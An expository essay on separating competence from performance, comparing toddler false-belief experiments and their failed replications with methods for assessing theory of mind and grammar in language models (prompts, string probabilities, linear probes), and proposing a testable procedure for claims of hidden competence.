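If the demands of the task hide what toddlers understand, reducing those demands should reveal it. In *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*, Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) named three things a child has to do at once: keep track of the character's belief, understand the question and produce an answer, and suppress the urge to point to the object's real location.

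In their story, Emma moves her apple from one container to another and goes outside. Her brother Ethan then takes the apple away, so neither container holds it and the urge to point to its real location should be weak. To make answering easier, the experimenter also showed the child two pictures at two points in the story and asked a simple question, such as "Where is Emma's ball?" Finally, the child saw pictures of both containers and was asked where Emma would look for her apple. Of 32 toddlers, 25 pointed to the container where she had left it.

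When the practice questions came with only one picture, 19 of another 32 toddlers were right, which is close to chance. The difference between these 19 and the 25 who were right after two-picture practice could also be due to chance. The difference was more convincing among the younger half of each group, where 13 of 16 were right after two-picture practice and 6 of 16 after one-picture practice. In a version where the urge to point to the real location was strong, toddlers failed even after two-picture practice, as Setoh and colleagues had predicted.

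Toddlers could also have produced these results through a simpler habit, pointing to the last place they saw the apple. Emma believes the apple is in the container it was in just before Ethan took it away, so a toddler with this habit would pass without thinking about Emma. The same toddler would fail when the apple ends up in the other container. The practice may therefore have helped toddlers to answer without revealing any understanding of belief. In *Can processing demands explain toddlers’ performance in false-belief tasks?*, Rubio-Fernández, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2017) also disputed the explanation, arguing that children of this age had mostly performed at chance in earlier tasks with a weak pull towards reality.

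### Looking instead of answering

Other researchers asked children no question and instead measured where they look. In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon reported evidence that 15-month-old infants understand false beliefs. They relied on infants' tendency to look longer at unexpected events, such as a person reaching for an object's real location when she should believe it is elsewhere. Researchers still commonly cite success at this age, for example in *Preschoolers represent others' false beliefs about emotions* (2021).

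Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds look in advance at the place where a person with a false belief is about to search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, tried twice to reproduce this result, with 48 and then 78 children, and failed both times. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, used the original films to test 160 toddlers, with two of the original researchers taking part. Only about half of the toddlers looked at the right place in advance, even when they did not have to take a false belief into account.

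ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between many laboratories, started with an easier distinction, between a person who knows where something is and one who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports that the looks of 703 adults differed between the two cases. The looks of 521 toddlers did not differ as predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to where a person was going. The researchers leave open whether the toddlers lacked the competence or could not show it.

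These replications concern looking in advance, so they do not directly refute the results on how long infants look. They also don't show that toddlers lack an understanding of belief, because a test cannot measure that understanding if toddlers fail to predict even simple actions in it. But researchers cited the 2007 result for years as evidence of a hidden competence, and it can no longer be used that way. Claims that a language model knows more than it says can fail in the same way, because a new measure may find a success that other laboratories cannot reproduce.

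### Fair comparisons

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers comparing humans and machines should also distinguish competence from performance. A machine that does worse than people when tested under harder conditions than they were may still have the same ability.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives an example with nested sentences like the one about the barista. In one study, people matched subjects and verbs in such sentences better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those in the human experiment.

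A fair comparison between people and language models requires equally demanding tests, but it is hard to say when two tests are equally demanding. The same instructions can be easy for a person and confusing for a base model. Giving the model a few examples may only explain the task, as the instructions did for the people, or it may teach the model something. To match the demands, a researcher already needs to know what is difficult for each.

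### Probabilities, probes and trying

Hu and Levy identify a model's competence with the probabilities it assigns to strings of words. One argument for this view is that training shapes these probabilities directly. Another is that a researcher can compare them without asking the model to understand a question.

He, Nie and colleagues (2024) object in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* that probabilities are still output and partly reflect statistical patterns in text. They look for competence in the activations instead. They trained a linear probe to tell acceptable from unacceptable sentences in pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". They tested three models, each in base and chat versions, and compared the probe with string probabilities and with prompts that asked which sentence was better English. Averaged over the models, the probe scored 97%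 on syntax and the prompts 56.1%, where guessing would give about 50%. String probabilities fell in between.

He and colleagues also checked how well a probe could do without the model. They replaced each sentence's activations with a random vector and corrected the score:

corrected score = score with real activations × (1 + (0.5 − score with random vectors) / 0.5).

If a probe scored 0.9 with real activations and 0.6 with random vectors, the corrected score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. But a random vector contains no information about a sentence that was not in the probe's training data. Unless training sentences recur in the test set, the score with random vectors should stay near 0.5 and the correction should change little.

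The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples of the task, while the prompts contained none. He et al. suggest that the probe could serve as a reliable ground truth for competence, but its score alone cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

In 2024, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it was, in effect, trying. This definition does not tie competence to any single measurement, and it fits how people normally judge each other. If a pianist declines to play, people don't usually conclude that she can't. Similarly, a base model that responds to a question about Noor with another quiz question isn't trying to answer, so its response is weak evidence of what it can do.

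It is hard to tell when a model is trying. A person can say that she is trying, and we can see her effort or offer her a reward. For a model, researchers need a sign of trying other than success. Otherwise they could dismiss every failure as a lack of trying, and the definition would not rule out competence in any model.

### What can get in the way

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. They note that researchers readily say a model got the right answer without having the ability, but seldom consider that it may have the ability and still get the answer wrong. In their view, applying the distinction in only one direction, without a good reason, suggests a bias against machines. They describe three kinds of interference that can make a model fail at a task despite having the ability.

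A model may fail a test because of a task demand, which is something the test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers disagree, for example, about letter puzzles in which a model sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. One team concluded that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run a program.

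Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from other parts. If a model fails an analogy task because it miscounts, but the parts it uses for analogies work, it can reason by analogy. This is a good criterion, but applying it requires knowing which parts do what. It also doesn't settle what counts as part of the ability. In the experiments by Pi and colleagues, GPT-4 did much better once the story stated that Anna had recognised the ice cream. Whether GPT-4 had the ability all along depends on whether working out that Anna recognised the ice cream is a task demand or part of theory of mind.

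A limit on computation can also interfere with performance. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat part of its processing many times before choosing a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because the "____ were too big". After a few repetitions it preferred "jars", and after more it preferred "glow sticks", the right answer. The weights and the text stayed the same, and the model wrote nothing in between.

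But if ideal conditions include unlimited computation, the definition becomes very broad. A model that could follow simple instructions without error could carry out a belief-tracking program like SymbolicToM step by step and pass the test. Under this definition, the model could track beliefs even before anyone gave it the program.

The third kind is a conflict between mechanisms. Researchers trained small networks to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A network first memorised the answers to its training problems and then developed a general method. For a while, the memorised answers still interfered, so the network did badly on new problems even though it already had the general method. There is direct evidence of this hidden competence, because researchers had worked out the method from the network's internal computations.

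*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* suggests something similar for beliefs. Models may have learned to associate the word "thinks" with false beliefs, and this habit may help or hinder real reasoning about beliefs rather than replace it. That is possible, but nobody has yet isolated such reasoning in these models the way researchers isolated the method for addition.

### The same answers or the same computation?

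People disagree about whether a model has theory of mind partly because they disagree about what having it means. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them by the same computations.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman compare this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that would not show that the test is useless for children. According to Hu, Sosa and Ullman, the distinction between a model's answers and how it reaches them explains much of the conflicting evidence on language models. Most studies with positive results compare answers,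 while most with negative results use altered stories to find out how the model reaches them.

The main objection to the second standard is that we don't know what computation people use. People may apply a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or respond more directly to visible cues. Van Duijn and colleagues add that it is even less clear how these accounts would apply to a language model.

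It may also be wrong to require that a model use the same method as people. Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to assume that a method different from the human one can't be genuine competence. A network with a general method for addition can add, even if no person adds that way, whereas one that only looks up memorised sums cannot. Millière and Rathkopf therefore ask whether a model's method is general and flexible.

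Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a starting point but not as a requirement. One might object that it is the only proper standard, since people provide the only undisputed examples of thinking in language and models learn from human text. But if the definition of an ability included how brains carry it out, no computer could have that ability, whatever it did, and experiments to test for it would be pointless.

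For false-belief tasks, their standard seems the most useful of the three. The story determines what Noor believes, so a method can be right about her without resembling the one humans use. But a method can be more or less general. GPT-4o's predictions about Jason and the fruit corresponded only loosely to its predictions about Jason and the films, so its method was general within one set of items but much less so across both.

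### The sceptical case

A sceptic can accept all these examples of interference and still doubt that "competence" refers to anything definite in a language model. Prompts, string probabilities and probes give different results, and each method has its defenders. He et al. treat the highest-scoring measure as the closest to competence, but a high score does not show that a measure is accurate. The ranking also varies, since Hu and Levy found cases in which prompts did better than probabilities. If no method is a better guide to competence than the others, a model may just do well under some conditions and badly under others, without having an underlying level of ability that one of the methods reveals.

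There is more independent evidence for separating competence from performance in people than in language models. Speakers who garble a sentence often notice and correct it, and memory limits also show up in tasks unrelated to grammar. In a language model, the same weights store what it has learned and determine how it responds to a question, so there may be no boundary between knowing and answering on which to base the distinction.

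It is also unclear which system is supposed to have the competence. Researchers often treat a base model and its instruction-tuned version as one system under different conditions, but tuning changes the weights. The tuning procedure also varies. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, some developers only train a model further on example answers, while others add training on preferences or rewards for answers that a program can check.

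Tuning raised the odds of a right answer on the 192 passages by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which would turn a score of 60% into about 68%. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* found no clear effect of tuning. Even a definite gain would not show that the base model already had the ability. One hypothesis is that tuning rewards a model for coordinating with another person's perspective. If so, it might teach some of what the test measures.

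Evidence from probes is mixed as well. In tests of grammar and the properties of things, He and colleagues found that tuning left probe scores much the same, and concluded that it improves performance without changing competence much. But when Bortoletto and colleagues probed for characters' beliefs instead, tuning considerably raised accuracy in some models, and therefore their competence, if that is what probes measure.

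Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a capacity missing from a model alone may appear once developers add external memory or a program that checks its steps. When a model with SymbolicToM answers correctly, the combined system tracks beliefs, but this doesn't mean that the model tracked them on its own.

The sceptic's most serious objection is that nobody can refute a claim of hidden competence, because its defender can always blame a failure on some obstacle. If a model fails, the defender can say the question was badly worded. If it fails with better wording, the defender can say it needed more time or some other mechanism interfered.

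This protection has a drawback, which we can show with Bayes' rule. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a model without it fails the test 90% of the time. The table gives the probability that the model has the ability after one failure or one success, depending on how often we expect a model with the ability to fail. The numbers are invented.

| Expected failures of an able model | Probability of ability after a failure | Probability of ability after a success |
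|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 36% | 83% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the defender assumes so many obstacles that a model with the ability would fail as often as one without it, so neither failure nor success is evidence about whether a model has the ability.

### How much of the sceptical case holds?

The objection that claims of competence can't be refuted applies to one way of arguing for them, not to the distinction between competence and performance. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a failure is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having it. By that standard, a merely possible obstacle isn't enough to defend a claim of competence, but a specific obstacle, with evidence that it impairs the model in question, may explain the failure better than a missing ability does.

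Scientists can also learn about something without a privileged measure, by using several imperfect ones that go wrong for different reasons. For example, a model may fail a multiple-choice test because of the answer letters, while a probe may succeed because the probe itself learned the task. If answers, probes and interventions all indicated the same belief on the same stories, a common cause in the model would be a reasonable explanation. For beliefs, these measures often disagree, and then we don't have that evidence for a common cause.

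The objection about different systems seems right, within limits. To show that a base model has an ability, a researcher has to test the base model. Success after further training is at most a reason to look for the ability in the base model. The other defensible claims are similarly modest. One example is that a model can work out what Noor believes but fails when it has to answer with a letter. Unlike the claim that a model has theory of mind that tests don't reveal, this specifies what the model can do, what interferes and when.

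### When is a claim of hidden competence testable?

Take a base model that gets most multiple-choice questions about Noor wrong, and a researcher who believes that the letters are to blame.

A researcher who suspects that lettered answer options cause a model's failure on belief questions first needs evidence that doesn't come from those questions. She could ask plain questions about the story, such as which milk the coworker poured, once with lettered options and once as a sentence to complete. If the model completes the sentences correctly but picks the wrong letters, it has trouble with lettered options in general. If it picks the right letter for 95% of the plain questions, the letters by themselves don't explain its failure on belief questions.

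She might reply that the model can handle letters or beliefs, but not both at once. Setoh and colleagues similarly attribute toddlers' failures to the combined demands of the task. The reply is legitimate if it leads to a prediction. In this case, the letters should impair the model's answers just as much on a question that is as difficult as the one about Noor but doesn't involve beliefs.

Next, she has to remove the letters and nothing else. The model should read each version of the story and complete "Noor believes the pitcher contains", with no hint that people can be mistaken. Many aids that researchers have tried, such as deleting everything a character missed, change more than one thing.

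The same change should not produce success in a model that lacks the ability. A low score alone can't identify such a model, so a partial solution is to remove the information needed to answer. If the researcher deletes the sentence about whether Noor noticed the swap, the two versions become identical, and no system can determine from the story which answer is right. If the score on both versions stays high, the answer must be coming from somewhere else, such as the prompt or an aid prepared for each version.

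This control would not detect an aid that teaches the inference from seeing to believing. To detect one, the researcher still needs a weak model, perhaps an early version from the same training run. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 learned grammar long before it exceeded chance on the belief items, so its early versions could process sentences but probably could not yet work out beliefs. If those versions also passed the belief items with the aid, their success would come from the aid rather than from an ability they already had.

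Finally, the researcher needs evidence that the model uses what it represents about Noor. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a feature in a network even if it contributes little to what the network does. We are assuming that the representation of Noor's belief has little effect on the answers to the failed letter questions, so the researcher has to look for its effect elsewhere, such as when the model completes a sentence or predicts what Noor will do. If the model does use it there, removing the representation should make those answers worse and leave answers about the pitcher unchanged. Where companies withhold the activations, the researcher has only indirect evidence, such as whether a model that is wrong about what Noor noticed makes matching errors about what she will do.

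The researcher should decide in advance which results would make her give up the claim. If the model does just as badly when it completes a sentence instead of choosing a lettered answer, the lettered format was not masking the ability. She could then attribute the failure to the story's wording, but that would be a new claim that she would have to test from scratch.
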